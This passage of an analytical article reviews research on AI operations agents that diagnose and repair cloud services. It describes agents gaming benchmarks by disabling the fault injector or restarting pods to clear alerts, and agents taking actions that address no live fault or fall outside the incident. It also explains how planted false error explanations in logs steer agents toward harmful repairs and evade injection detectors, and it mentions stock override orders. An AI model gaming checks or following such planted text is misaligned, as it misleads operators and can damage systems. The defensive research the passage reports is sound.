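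The attacker tried to get the agent to make one of three repairs: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service to a version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting. The team tested each repair with three applications, two agents and two models, running each of the 36 combinations five times. The attack succeeded in 90 per cent of the 180 trials.

| Factor | Success rate of the attack |
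|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet 97%, AstronomyShop 92%, HotelReservation 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Language model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade 93%, software source 88%, security setting 88% |

A success meant that the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's, as judged by another language model. The 90 per cent is a rate of harmful proposals, not of servers broken into. The team checked 20 of the judgements by hand and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be up to about 14 per cent. The paper's breakdown of failures covers 20 runs, although a 90 per cent success rate implies 18 failures.

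The attack's success depended slightly more on the application than on the model. In HotelReservation, outsiders could affect only traces that contained web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the planted text. AstronomyShop produced a lot of telemetry that outsiders could not influence, so the agent was less likely to open a tainted record. An operator can reduce its exposure by changing what it logs, but the attack still succeeded in four out of five trials on the most resistant application.

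Even without the alert, the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs when a Flash agent on GPT-4.1 inspected each application on a schedule.

### Why a false explanation worked where commands failed

Pasquini and colleagues then replaced the false explanations with ten stock prompt injections from public sources, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They kept the same delivery method and tested the configuration that had been easiest to attack. None of the injections worked. In 54 per cent of runs the agent recognised an attack and proposed countermeasures, and in 43 per cent it ignored the text. The remaining runs reached their step limit.

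Only the wording changed, so the wording must explain the difference. A crude command contradicts the agent's task and resembles attacks that companies train their models to resist. A false explanation does neither, and it looks like progress because the agent's job is to find a cause and a remedy. The main clue that the text was planted is the repair advice inside a username, which genuine error logs rarely contain. The experiment does not show whether the lack of conflict with the task or the unfamiliar wording mattered more.

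Programs that scan for prompt injection also missed most of the false explanations. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15 per cent. In *LogJack*, a test of agents that debug cloud services, Shah (2026) found that Microsoft's detector caught one of 32 malicious records and Google's caught none. Both flagged the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Timestamps, service names and references to procedures apparently made the text look like ordinary operational material.

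GPT-4o was fooled in much the same way. In all five trials, it resisted one of Shah's records, which contained an obvious attempt to override its instructions, but followed another, which cited an invented company procedure.

### Agents that only report

Taking away an agent's power to make changes does not protect its reports. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, without tools, as an assistant to security analysts. The model received synthetic log records of attacks, such as attempted database break-ins, in which one field contained text meant to make the attack look harmless. It had to classify each record, summarise it or recommend a response.

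Orders to disregard instructions never changed a classification, but a note that falsely claimed to come from the security team made the undefended model label 68 per cent of malicious records as benign. Summaries were even more vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict corrupted 96 per cent of them. Nearly all the corrupted summaries left out the attack, softened it or suggested that no action was needed, without explicitly labelling the event benign, so a monitor looking for false labels would have missed them.

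Pandey and Bhujang tried three defences: marking each field as untrusted data, combining this marking with the removal of suspicious keywords, and restricting the model to fixed forms of answer. Across all tasks and attack types, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6 per cent without a defence to 17.3, 13.2 and 11.8 per cent respectively. These averages include attacks that hardly ever worked, which a sensible attacker would not use. The most effective attack still corrupted 38 per cent of summaries when the model was restricted to fixed forms of answer.

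For an operator with read-only agents, such as the Kiro team, this means a stranger could remove the important fact from the engineer's brief. A source link beside each claim helps her check that claim but won't show her what the brief omits.

### Tests on newer models

The 90 per cent figure describes old models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Results of this kind go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that crude commands would succeed 92 per cent of the time on undefended classification, when the real rate was zero.

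Shah's tests, run in April 2026, included several newer models. An agent with tools for reading cloud data and running commands investigated 32 records containing malicious instructions, five times each. Ten harmless records served as a comparison. The test system intercepted every command, so nothing was damaged. The table shows the results for five of the eight models when their instructions allowed them to investigate and fix problems.

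| Model | Planted command, word for word | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

In runs with malicious records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command and noticed an injection 72 per cent of the time. But it ran some other dangerous command in 19.4 per cent of those runs and in none with harmless records, so the planted text seems to have affected it indirectly. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often with harmless records as with malicious ones, so it is a risk even without an attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one planted command as suspicious, deleted the part that would have sent data to an outsider, and ran the rest.

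Shah also told the agents to report their findings without making repairs. The share of trials in which they ran planted commands then fell to 1.9 per cent or less for every model except Llama, which still ran them in 30 per cent. The agents kept their tools, so the improvement depended entirely on their following the instruction.

Shah's figures are not directly comparable with those of Pasquini and colleagues. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 96 per cent of the time in one study and 52.5 per cent in the other. Shah counted only the planted command, word for word, whereas Pasquini and colleagues accepted an equivalent repair and tailored their text to each application. Some of Shah's records also resemble complete reports from the operator's own software, which an outsider who controls a single field could not easily produce. No attack on Sonnet succeeded, which is encouraging, but neither study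 tested it with tailored false explanations.

Zero successful attacks in one test also does not rule out success elsewhere. SC Media reports that Tenet got Claude Code, a coding agent, to run a malicious package after it read a false error report containing a supposed fix. The agent was using Sonnet 4.6. Tenet sells security products, and its demonstration shows that the attack is possible, not how often it works. Tenet also found that Sentry's own agent could read a false report and pass its analysis to a second agent. In a chain of agents such as Malik's, later agents might receive an outsider's claim as another agent's conclusion.

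Other recent models also resist simple attacks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as general-purpose agents. Stock injections succeeded in at most 5 per cent of cases, and attacks written by hand for each scenario succeeded in 2.1 to 5.6 per cent. *AgentDyn* concludes that published attacks lag behind defences, so these low rates may partly reflect weak attacks.

A low rate gives less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 8.8 per cent, Opus's rate in Shah's test, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 60 per cent of the time. Some operators require several runs to agree before the agent acts, as Malik does for critical decisions. If an attack fools each run with probability $p$, it fools at least two runs out of three with probability

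$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

At $p = 0.088$ this is about 0.02, so voting helps considerably, but at $p = 0.9$ it is 0.97, so voting makes the attack slightly more likely to succeed. The formula also assumes independent runs, though in practice all three may read the same tainted record and make the same mistake.

### Replacing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues propose removing outsiders' text before the agent reads it. An application's own code determines the format of its logs, so their defence, AIOpsShield, can identify which parts of a record come from users. They argue that an agent rarely needs those parts to diagnose a fault.

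Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs the attack program with a harmless marker in place of the false explanation. Any telemetry record that contains the marker has a field outsiders can write to. A language model then produces a template for each kind of such record, and automatic checks confirm that the template finds that field. No outsider's text is present at this stage, so an attacker cannot influence the templates. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend checking the templates by hand.

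While the agent is working, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces the marked fields with neutral labels, such as "User#12" for a username. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 500 errors. The original logs remain available to engineers.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the team repeated the attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. This is a much better result than any detector achieved, because AIOpsShield removes a sentence whether or not it is malicious and so does not depend on classifying it correctly.

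However, the test only repeated the earlier attacks and included none designed to get around the defence. An attacker who knew about AIOpsShield would look for a field that the setup had missed, or for text that made a record fail to match its template. Pasquini and colleagues think the defender has the advantage, because the defender can read the source code and the attacker usually cannot. To keep that advantage, the defender must keep the templates up to date. A team that deploys ten changes a day may add a new error message with any of them, and no template will cover that message until someone repeats the setup.

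The defence also applies only to telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot stop an attacker who plants a malicious tool or corrupts another source that the agent reads. Support tickets are particularly hard to protect because the agent needs the customer's own description of the problem.

To test whether the agent needs the missing text, the team gave a Flash agent on GPT-4.1 twelve tasks from AIOpsLab, three times each, with no attack. It completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time without AIOpsShield, so those tasks could not show whether the defence made it perform worse.

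Some faults do depend on the visitor's text. Suppose the online shop's checkout crashes on surnames that contain an apostrophe. If every surname were replaced by a label, the agent would see that checkout always fails for certain customers and never for others, but not what the failing surnames have in common. A broken link would be similarly hard to trace if the missing page appeared only as "URL#16". An operator could pass on safe facts about the hidden text, such as its length and whether it contains punctuation. That would help with the apostrophe, but an engineer would still have to check the original log to trace the broken link.

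### Filtering the input and limiting the actions

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that screens outsiders' text before a language model reads it and restricts what the model can do afterwards. The pipeline is for security operations, the work of detecting and containing intrusions. A program on each computer reports events to a central manager, which groups them into incidents and passes the incidents to the model.

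A filter is placed between the manager and the model. The filter is itself a call to a language model, with instructions to let through records that describe an attack and block those that contain an attacker's orders. A second filter checks the model's answer for private data.

The model selects from a fixed list of intents and cannot write commands itself. It can choose to block a network address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the manager already holds. It also supplies the target, such as the address to block, and the manager checks the target's format and fills in a prepared command. Downgrading the web server and adding a software source are not on the list, so a model that had accepted a false diagnosis could do either only if the operator had prepared a script for it.

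In its test, the input filter raised recall, the share of 200 adversarial inputs recognised, from 25.0 to 94.5 per cent. It wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because each accepted request now needed three calls to a language model. Using a small model to pick out the requests that needed full screening cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0 per cent.

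The test inputs limit what an operator can conclude from these figures. Koutidis and colleagues took 150 prompts from collections designed to make chatbots produce harmful material, placed them in log lines, and disguised some of them to create 50 more. None was a plausible false diagnosis of the kind that passed Microsoft's and Meta's detectors every time. A filter that looks for orders may well miss a sentence that only offers an explanation. The 94.5 per cent is not directly comparable with AIOpsShield's perfect score, because the two were tested against different attacks.

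The fixed list has limits too, because the model can still choose the wrong action from it. In a live trial with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. In 36 cases it correctly chose to block the attacking address. In one it chose to stop a process but named an invalid target, which the manager's format check would have rejected. In the other four it chose to block an address when the scenario called for disabling a user account. All 41 actions required human approval, and the team carried out none of them, so the trial did not test how they would affect a running system.

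A format check cannot detect a target that is valid but wrong. If a false log entry caused the model to misidentify the shop's payment provider as an attacker, the manager would receive a properly formatted address and a permitted action. Blocking that address would stop customers from paying. Koutidis and colleagues recognise that the choice of action and target remains open to attack.

The list suits security work better than general repair, because most of its actions are meant to contain threats. An operational agent also needs to change configurations and roll services back to earlier versions. Adding downgrades to the list would restore the option that attackers exploited most successfully in AIOpsLab, unless the operator also set in advance which versions the agent could choose.

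### False measurements in networks

Much of a network's telemetry consists of counters and alarms, where an outsider has less room to insert a written explanation. An attacker can falsify the numbers instead, but usually needs more access to do so. Pasquini and colleagues cite two studies of such falsification. Both concern automated network defence by agents trained through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

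Molina-Markham and colleagues (2021) showed that tampering with telemetry could mislead a defending agent. Their attacker already had high privileges, for example through a remote-control program on a target machine. Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas (2025) studied an attacker who steers the defending agent's actions by changing the signals it receives. The attacker had already compromised part of the system and could alter or create logs and alerts at will.

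| Study | What the attacker controls | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Text in some error records | Public interface only |
| Pandey and Bhujang | Text in log fields | Ability to send traffic to a public service |
| Shah | Instructions in cloud logs and reports | For application logs, an ordinary user's; build logs may require contributing code |
| Tenet's demonstration | A complete error report | An exposed Sentry identifier |
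| Koutidis and colleagues | At least one application log and some network traffic | Control of a log source that the pipeline reads |
| Molina-Markham and colleagues | Telemetry from the target | High privileges on the target |
| Burbano and colleagues | Logs and alerts, including invented ones | A partly compromised system |

An intruder with the access described in the last two rows can already do a lot of damage directly. Misleading the controller could extend that damage to machines the intruder has not reached, because the controller has authority over them. Neither study used a language model or tested a controller that routes traffic using false information about which links exist or how busy they are.

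Feeding an agent false data may be easier in mobile networks, because some of their measurements come from users' handsets, which the operator does not control. In principle, someone with a modified phone could report false signal levels without breaking into anything. One phone would have little effect on the average for a busy cell, but it could have more at night or in a rural cell with few users.

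Replacing users' text would not help against a false number, since the number looks like any other measurement and the agent needs it. A second measurement from elsewhere can help. The traffic that router A records sending over a link should roughly match what router B records receiving, apart from losses:

$$|\,\text{sent by A} - \text{received by B} - \text{lost on the link}\,| \le \text{tolerance}$$

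An attacker who controls only router A can report that a crowded link is nearly idle, but router B's figures will disagree. The agent should then hold back any change that relies on either figure. This check works only if the loss figure does not come from A, because the attacker could otherwise invent losses that make the numbers agree. An attacker who controls both routers, or the collector that gathers their reports, can make all the figures match. Bilal and colleagues ask for independent evidence before a change. To tell whether evidence is independent, the operator has to know which devices and collectors each measurement passed through.

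## How often agents find the right cause and choose a safe repair

Even when no attacker has tampered with its telemetry, an agent can blame the wrong component, or find the right one and choose a repair that does not work. Researchers measure how often these errors happen by deliberately breaking a test system, so they know the correct answer in advance.

### How a benchmark scores an agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To test an operational agent, researchers usually install a test application on a Kubernetes cluster and run a program that imitates its customers. They inject a fault, for example by changing the network port of one service so that other services can no longer reach it. The agent can read telemetry and run commands that change the system. It may have to notice that something is wrong (detection), name the faulty component (localisation), explain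 the fault (diagnosis) and fix it (repair).

AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks that appeared in 2025, run live systems on which an agent can try a repair, whereas many other benchmarks use recorded telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues ran their attack experiments in AIOpsLab. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) describe in *SREGym* how the two benchmarks score agents and where they fall short. They present a rival benchmark, so they have a reason to look for weaknesses.

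AIOpsLab scores detection, localisation, diagnosis and repair as four separate tasks, although in a real incident the diagnosis shapes the repair. It also compares an agent's diagnosis with a fixed label, so a correct diagnosis that is worded differently can score zero. ITBench compares the diagnosis with a map of how the failure spread, and building that map takes a lot of annotation for every fault.

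An agent could also pass some repair tasks without repairing anything. In both benchmarks, the program that causes the fault runs in a pod that an agent can find and switch off. A script that keeps restarting pods would pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair tasks, because the restarts clear the alert while the defect remains.

SREGym hides its fault injector from the agent, which must diagnose and repair each of 90 problems. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether the diagnosis names the right component, kind of fault and extent. A diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. A human expert agreed with 95 of 100 of the model's verdicts. A program then checks the repair on the running system by testing whether the fault has gone, customers' requests succeed and the services are healthy.

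### Scores on single incidents

Clark and colleagues tested two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and Stratus, an operations agent that can undo a failed repair and try again. Each agent attempted every problem three times.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
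| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The last column shows results from runs with noise, meaning small disturbances that were unrelated to the fault and cleared by themselves, such as a pod that crashed and restarted. Two disturbances began every five minutes. Noise lowered the diagnosis rate of every agent, by about ten percentage points for three of the four. Repair rates barely changed except for Stratus with Sonnet, whose rate fell from 78.5 to 61.1 per cent.

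Stratus with Sonnet repaired more faults than it diagnosed correctly. In almost 24 per cent of its runs without noise, it fixed the fault despite a wrong diagnosis. These runs made up about three in ten of its successful repairs. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause. At other times it detected that its first repair had failed and kept trying. It made 3.8 attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. The extra attempts did no harm on a test cluster, but on a live service each is another change based on a wrong diagnosis.

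A correct diagnosis did not guarantee a repair either. Codex failed to repair about a quarter of the faults it had diagnosed correctly.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of fault. On the 34 problems that Clark and colleagues took from AIOpsLab and ITBench, the three stronger agents both diagnosed and repaired 58 to 64 per cent. On 13 problems of kinds that those benchmarks lack, such as failing disks and interacting faults, they did both for 15 to 28 per cent. The second range is imprecise because each agent had only 39 runs on these problems. Claude Code succeeded more often on them with noise (19 runs) than without it (11), although noise is very unlikely to have helped.

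SREGym penalises collateral damage only if it is still there at the end. A repair that leaves the shop unable to take orders fails, but an agent that breaks a healthy service for ten minutes and then restores it gets full marks. The test systems are also small, with about 40 services in the largest application, while big companies run thousands.

### Sixty faults in an hour

In most benchmarks, including SREGym, the agent knows there is an incident to solve. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead put an agent in charge of a running application for 90 minutes and injected about 60 faults during the first hour, increasingly close together. Some faults were chaos-style disruptions, such as a broken network connection. Others were plausible code changes that contained a defect but had passed the usual tests.

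The agent starts fresh every two minutes with the full alert history and its own saved notes, and has 110 seconds to work. Nobody tells it when a fault begins or which alerts belong together. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes.

An agent earns credit for each fault in three stages. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 if it grouped the alerts correctly, located the cause and repaired the fault, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ faults,

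$$\text{score} = 100\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right)\frac{1}{N}\sum \frac{a + ab + abc}{3}$$

A repair therefore adds to the score only if the agent also located the cause. Even one attempt at a forbidden operation, such as reading a protected secret, sets the term $d$ to 1 and halves the score.

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of them on two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults. Keep-agent had the best score, 41.3. It uses fixed rules to group the alerts and calls a language model once in each two-minute round for a diagnosis and a repair plan. A runbook program with no language model scored 33.5, more than every other combination of method and model. It looks up each alert in a table and applies the listed action.

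The repair rate of 2.4 per cent is a poor guide to ordinary operations. Few operators face 60 faults in an hour, the ten methods tested did not include a human engineer, and an agent got only about two to six turns per fault. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that neither model is the most capable available. They also tested a ReAct agent running on Kimi K2.5 with fewer faults, each of which lasted until the agent repaired it or the run ended.

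| Faults per run | Alerts grouped correctly | Cause located | Fault repaired | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 72.8% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| About 60 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The runs differed in several other ways, so the table cannot show how much of the decline was due to the number of faults. In the lightest runs, the agent again repaired more faults than it explained, partly because the scoring only accepts an explanation that exactly matches the recorded cause.

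SRE-Marathon measures collateral damage more thoroughly than SREGym, but almost none of these measurements affect the score. The score includes a penalty for forbidden operations, which no method attempted. Tian and colleagues report two other figures separately. One is the share of actions outside the services the incident could affect, which reached 35 per cent for ReAct on GPT-5.6 Luna.

The other compares the harm to users with the harm in a run where no agent acted. In 7 of the 19 combinations, users were worse off with the agent or the runbook program than with neither. A method that makes one plan per round from retrieved telemetry did worst, increasing the harm by 50 per cent.

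But these comparisons are noisy. The agent ORBIT never carried out a repair, yet users fared 7 per cent better with it running on Kimi K2.5 than with no agent, which must be chance. Another agent, OpsMem, took five actions in three runs and appeared to increase the harm by 24 per cent. Smaller differences therefore mean little, and an operator would need repeated runs to tell whether an agent helped or did harm.

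### The mistakes that recur

Clark and colleagues read through their agents' work and found that all of the agents tended to treat the first plausible abnormality as the cause and to interpret later evidence in its favour. In one problem, the front page of an online shop had lost a setting that it needed to send requests. Stratus noticed that another service had a low memory limit, declared this the cause and raised the limit. Claude Code concluded that the tracing system was the cause. Neither agent inspected the front page in any of its runs.

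In another problem, a service kept crashing because someone had changed its database password. The agents often blamed a lack of memory, even though they had seen that the service could reach the database but not log in. One agent mentioned the command that sets the password several times and still blamed memory. That agent already had the evidence, so more telemetry would not have helped.

Agents also mistake correlation for cause. One application was slow because a bad setting made its programs constantly clear unused memory, in a cluster with little spare capacity. The agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services, while the second service's own work took microseconds. It concluded that a network rule was delaying traffic between them and proposed a fix for this nonexistent rule.

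Palcuie describes the same weakness in real incidents at Anthropic, his employer, where engineers use Claude to help keep Claude running. In a talk in London in March 2026, he gave the example of a broken cache that Claude diagnosed as a shortage of capacity, according to daily.dev's summary of a press report. The cache saves intermediate results so that the servers don't have to recompute them. When it fails, the same number of requests takes more work, which can look like a surge in demand. Adding servers might help for a while but would not fix the cache.

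Claude did better when the logs contained the cause. *Anthropic Uses Claude for Its Own Incident Response* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found an unhandled exception during a New Year's Eve incident in which requests were failing with server errors. It also caught a case of fraud that engineers would have missed. However, its incident reviews read well but missed the root causes, and it lacked the knowledge that engineers build up about a system over years.

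Palcuie's criticism goes against his employer's commercial interest, which makes it more credible than the praise. But as a reliability engineer, he also has a stake in the view that companies still need reliability engineers. He offers a handful of cases and no error rate, but the cases match what Clark and colleagues saw under controlled conditions.

A third mistake is treating a symptom instead of the cause. When SREGym made a disk return read errors, the databases on it crashed. In nine runs without noise, no agent considered a faulty disk. They blamed dropped connections, too much traffic or an application that handled errors badly. Restarting the databases would not have helped for long, because they would still have had to read from the same disk.

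Symptoms can also outlast their trigger. In one SREGym problem, requests time out after 50 milliseconds and the system retries each one up to 30 times. When processor capacity briefly runs short, requests time out and the retries add load, which keeps the system slow after the shortage ends. The agents usually found one of the two conditions behind failures like this, but never explained how the two interacted.

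SRE-Marathon's records suggest that agents often fail because they choose the wrong repair. For most methods, more than half of the actions targeted a service with a live fault, but nearly all of those actions failed to repair it. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service, then tried two ineffective configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's policy checks rejected before choosing the correct rollback. The benchmark removed the fault two minutes later, before the rollback could take effect.

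Finally, agents act when no action is needed, for example by raising the memory limit of a healthy service. In SRE-Marathon, Keep-agent running on Kimi K2.5 took 69 actions, and 46 per cent of them addressed no live fault. Only 1.4 per cent fell outside the affected services, because an action on a fault that has already ended can still be within the scope of the incident the agent cites. The benchmarks give agents little reason to hold back. Every SREGym problem contains a real fault, so an agent never earns credit for correctly leaving the system alone.

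### What a wrong repair costs

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what a wrong repair costs. Suppose an agent is right with probability $p$, a right repair saves $G$ minutes of outage, and a wrong one adds $L$ minutes. The average saving per incident, and the accuracy at which it is zero, are

$$pG - (1-p)L, \qquad p^* = \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a correct repair saves 30 minutes and a wrong one adds 300, an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time makes incidents longer on average. Averaged over all incidents, its correct repairs save 27 minutes and its wrong ones add 30, a net loss of 3 minutes per incident. It would need to be right about 91 per cent of the time to break even. If the operator can undo wrong repairs so that each adds only 20 minutes, the same agent saves an average of 25 minutes per incident, and the break-even accuracy falls to 40 per cent. In this example, making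 repairs reversible therefore saves far more time than raising accuracy by a few points.

The formula assumes that every repair either helps or harms, but a failed repair may change nothing. An operator therefore needs to know how often repairs cause harm, which a benchmark that reports only success leaves out. Stratus with Sonnet repaired 78.5 per cent of SREGym's faults. If each successful repair saved 30 minutes, it would save an average of about 23.6 minutes per incident. If each harmful repair lost 300 minutes, it would break even when 7.9 per cent of incidents ended in one. Stratus failed in 21.5 per cent of its runs, but its score does not distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones.

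An agent can also hand over the cases it is likely to get wrong, if someone can identify them. For example, the agent with 90 per cent accuracy might be right 98 per cent of the time on four-fifths of incidents and 58 per cent of the time on the rest. If it acted only on the first group and called an engineer for the second, it would save almost 19 minutes per incident instead of losing 3.

Asking a model how confident it is may not help identify unsafe proposals. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to propose operations, such as restarting a job or revoking a user's access, and to state their confidence. In many cases the model was shown outdated information, so a reasonable proposal had become unsafe. The models put their confidence in the top tenth of the scale for 87 per cent of their proposals. A safe proposal was about equally likely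 to have a higher or lower confidence than an unsafe one. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, did no better.

This was a hard test of the models' confidence, because they could not see what had changed. It shows that an agent's confidence cannot replace checking the system again. The models that never declined to act all had the same rate of unsafe actions, 41.7 per cent, so that figure reflects the mix of test cases much more than the models themselves.

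Zheng and colleagues had more success with a check immediately before the system acts. In a database test, one guard checked the specific conditions that made an action safe. It blocked every action made unsafe by the kinds of change it covered, and none that such a change had left safe. It did not catch any of five further hazards that its conditions left out. A simpler guard, which refused to act whenever the record's own version number had changed since the system read it, blocked 80 per cent of the actions that a change had left safe.

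### Deciding whether to intervene

In July 2026, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, proposed to build this cost asymmetry into the agent's choice. Their system can apply a repair, call a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing. It receives a diagnosis and a list of possible repairs from other programs and decides only what to do with them. Its goal is to resolve as many incidents as possible while keeping false repairs, which fail or make matters worse, below a limit $\varepsilon$:

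$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{false repairs}] \le \varepsilon$$

The system first estimates three risks for each possible repair. The blast radius depends on which other services rely on the service being repaired. Reversibility is the probability of a successful rollback, learned from past attempts. Uncertainty is measured by how much five models disagree when predicting the outcome, and they will probably disagree more about unfamiliar incidents. Each risk has its own limit, and the system rules out any repair that breaches one.

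Separate limits on blast radius and reversibility distinguish actions that would otherwise receive the same single score. Restarting a database and clearing a cache might both have a 70 per cent chance of success. In an example by Dai and colleagues, the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98.

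The system then ranks the remaining repairs, partly by the outcomes of similar past incidents. Before it applies the top-ranked one, it compares its expected benefit with that of calling an engineer. This comparison takes into account the diagnosis program's confidence, the importance of the service and how busy the on-call engineers are.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Train Ticket, a booking application with 41 services. They injected 1,664 faults of 11 kinds, such as lost network packets and overloaded processors, and tried repairs in isolated copies of the system. They used 70 per cent of the resulting 8,320 recorded decisions for training and 15 per cent for the final test. The limit on false repairs was 10 per cent.

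| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Proposed method without the risk limits | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
| Proposed method with a fixed threshold for calling a person | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full proposed method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The full method did best in both respects but exceeded its 10 per cent limit, which Dai and colleagues describe as a hard requirement. Their argument that the method controls the error rate depends on the training data covering whatever happens later, which they concede nobody can verify in practice.

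Much of the improvement came from acting less often. The resolved incidents include those that a person fixed after the system asked for help. The formula implies that false repairs are counted as a share of all decisions. If so, the 11.2 per cent all came from the 63.5 per cent of decisions that the system did not pass to a person, and at least 17.6 per cent of its own repairs were false, only slightly better than the runbook's 18.3 per cent. The system did choose well which cases to pass on, since the version with a fixed threshold passed cases on more often and still made more false repairs.

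With the figures used above, and even if every resolved incident saved 30 minutes, including those fixed by people, the full method would still lose an average of 10 minutes per incident and the runbook 32, because each false repair would lose 300 minutes. If a false repair could be undone with a loss of only 20 minutes, the method would save an average of 21 minutes per incident and the runbook 19. A limit of 10 per cent is therefore too loose for some services and needlessly strict for others, so an operator should base it on the time lost to a wrong repair.

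Another weakness is that the system was trained on the past decisions of a simulated operator, which chose at random a quarter of the time. Real engineers rarely try repairs they expect to fail, so real records would contain few examples of the mistakes the system must learn to avoid. Each test also involved a single fault with a known cause, which is easier than the overlapping faults in SRE-Marathon.

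### Separate agents for reading and writing

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the agent differently, by separating investigation from the ability to make changes. An Observer plans the investigation but cannot run commands. A Probe runs read-only commands. An Executor can change the system, but only with commands from an approved list, and it can have the Probe check the situation first. A Compressor shortens the results of every command before the Observer sees them.

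AOI succeeded on 66.3 per cent of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks, compared with 41.9 per cent for the best earlier system. Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence that separating reading from writing improves performance. But AOI also remembers earlier steps and shortens long outputs, either of which could help an agent keep track of an investigation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the separation. The result still suggests that separating reading from writing need not make an agent less capable.

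A task counted towards the 66.3 per cent if any of five attempts solved it, but an operator cannot rely on having five attempts during an outage. With one attempt per task, AOI solved 33.7 per cent of a subset of 63 tasks when it used a small model that a company could run on its own machines. Yang and colleagues then trained the Observer on the other 23 tasks, and the rate rose to 42.9 per cent, even though the 63 tasks included kinds of fault absent from the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 41.3 per cent, or about one task fewer.

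A second model rewrote 37 failed attempts into corrected plans, which AOI then received as guidance. This raised AOI's average success rate by 4.8 percentage points and made its results vary less from run to run.

The separation prevents careless commands from damaging the system during the investigation, when agents issue most of their commands. It offers less protection afterwards. The Observer decides when to call the Executor, and it relies on the Compressor's summaries, which may omit the line needed to identify the cause. If the diagnosis is wrong, the Executor can still apply an approved command to a healthy service.

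## What goes wrong when an agent optimises the wrong measure

An agent that repairs a service eventually finds out whether the service works again, but an agent that optimises a healthy service has no such end point. It keeps changing settings, capacity or code as long as a chosen measure, such as cost, response time or energy use, keeps improving. If that measure leaves out something the operator needs, the agent can follow its instructions exactly and still damage the service.

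### Three kinds of self-optimising software

Some optimisers tune configuration. Spanner, Google's distributed database, writes new data to storage in batches and later merges them. Merging often raises write amplification, the amount of data the database writes for each unit a user asks it to store, but merging rarely means each read has to search more files. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an agent of that name refined the rules for merging and cut write amplification by 20 per cent. Google DeepMind gives no figure for read speed, which an optimiser judged only on writing could sacrifice. The agent also contributed ideas for compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, that reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9 per cent.

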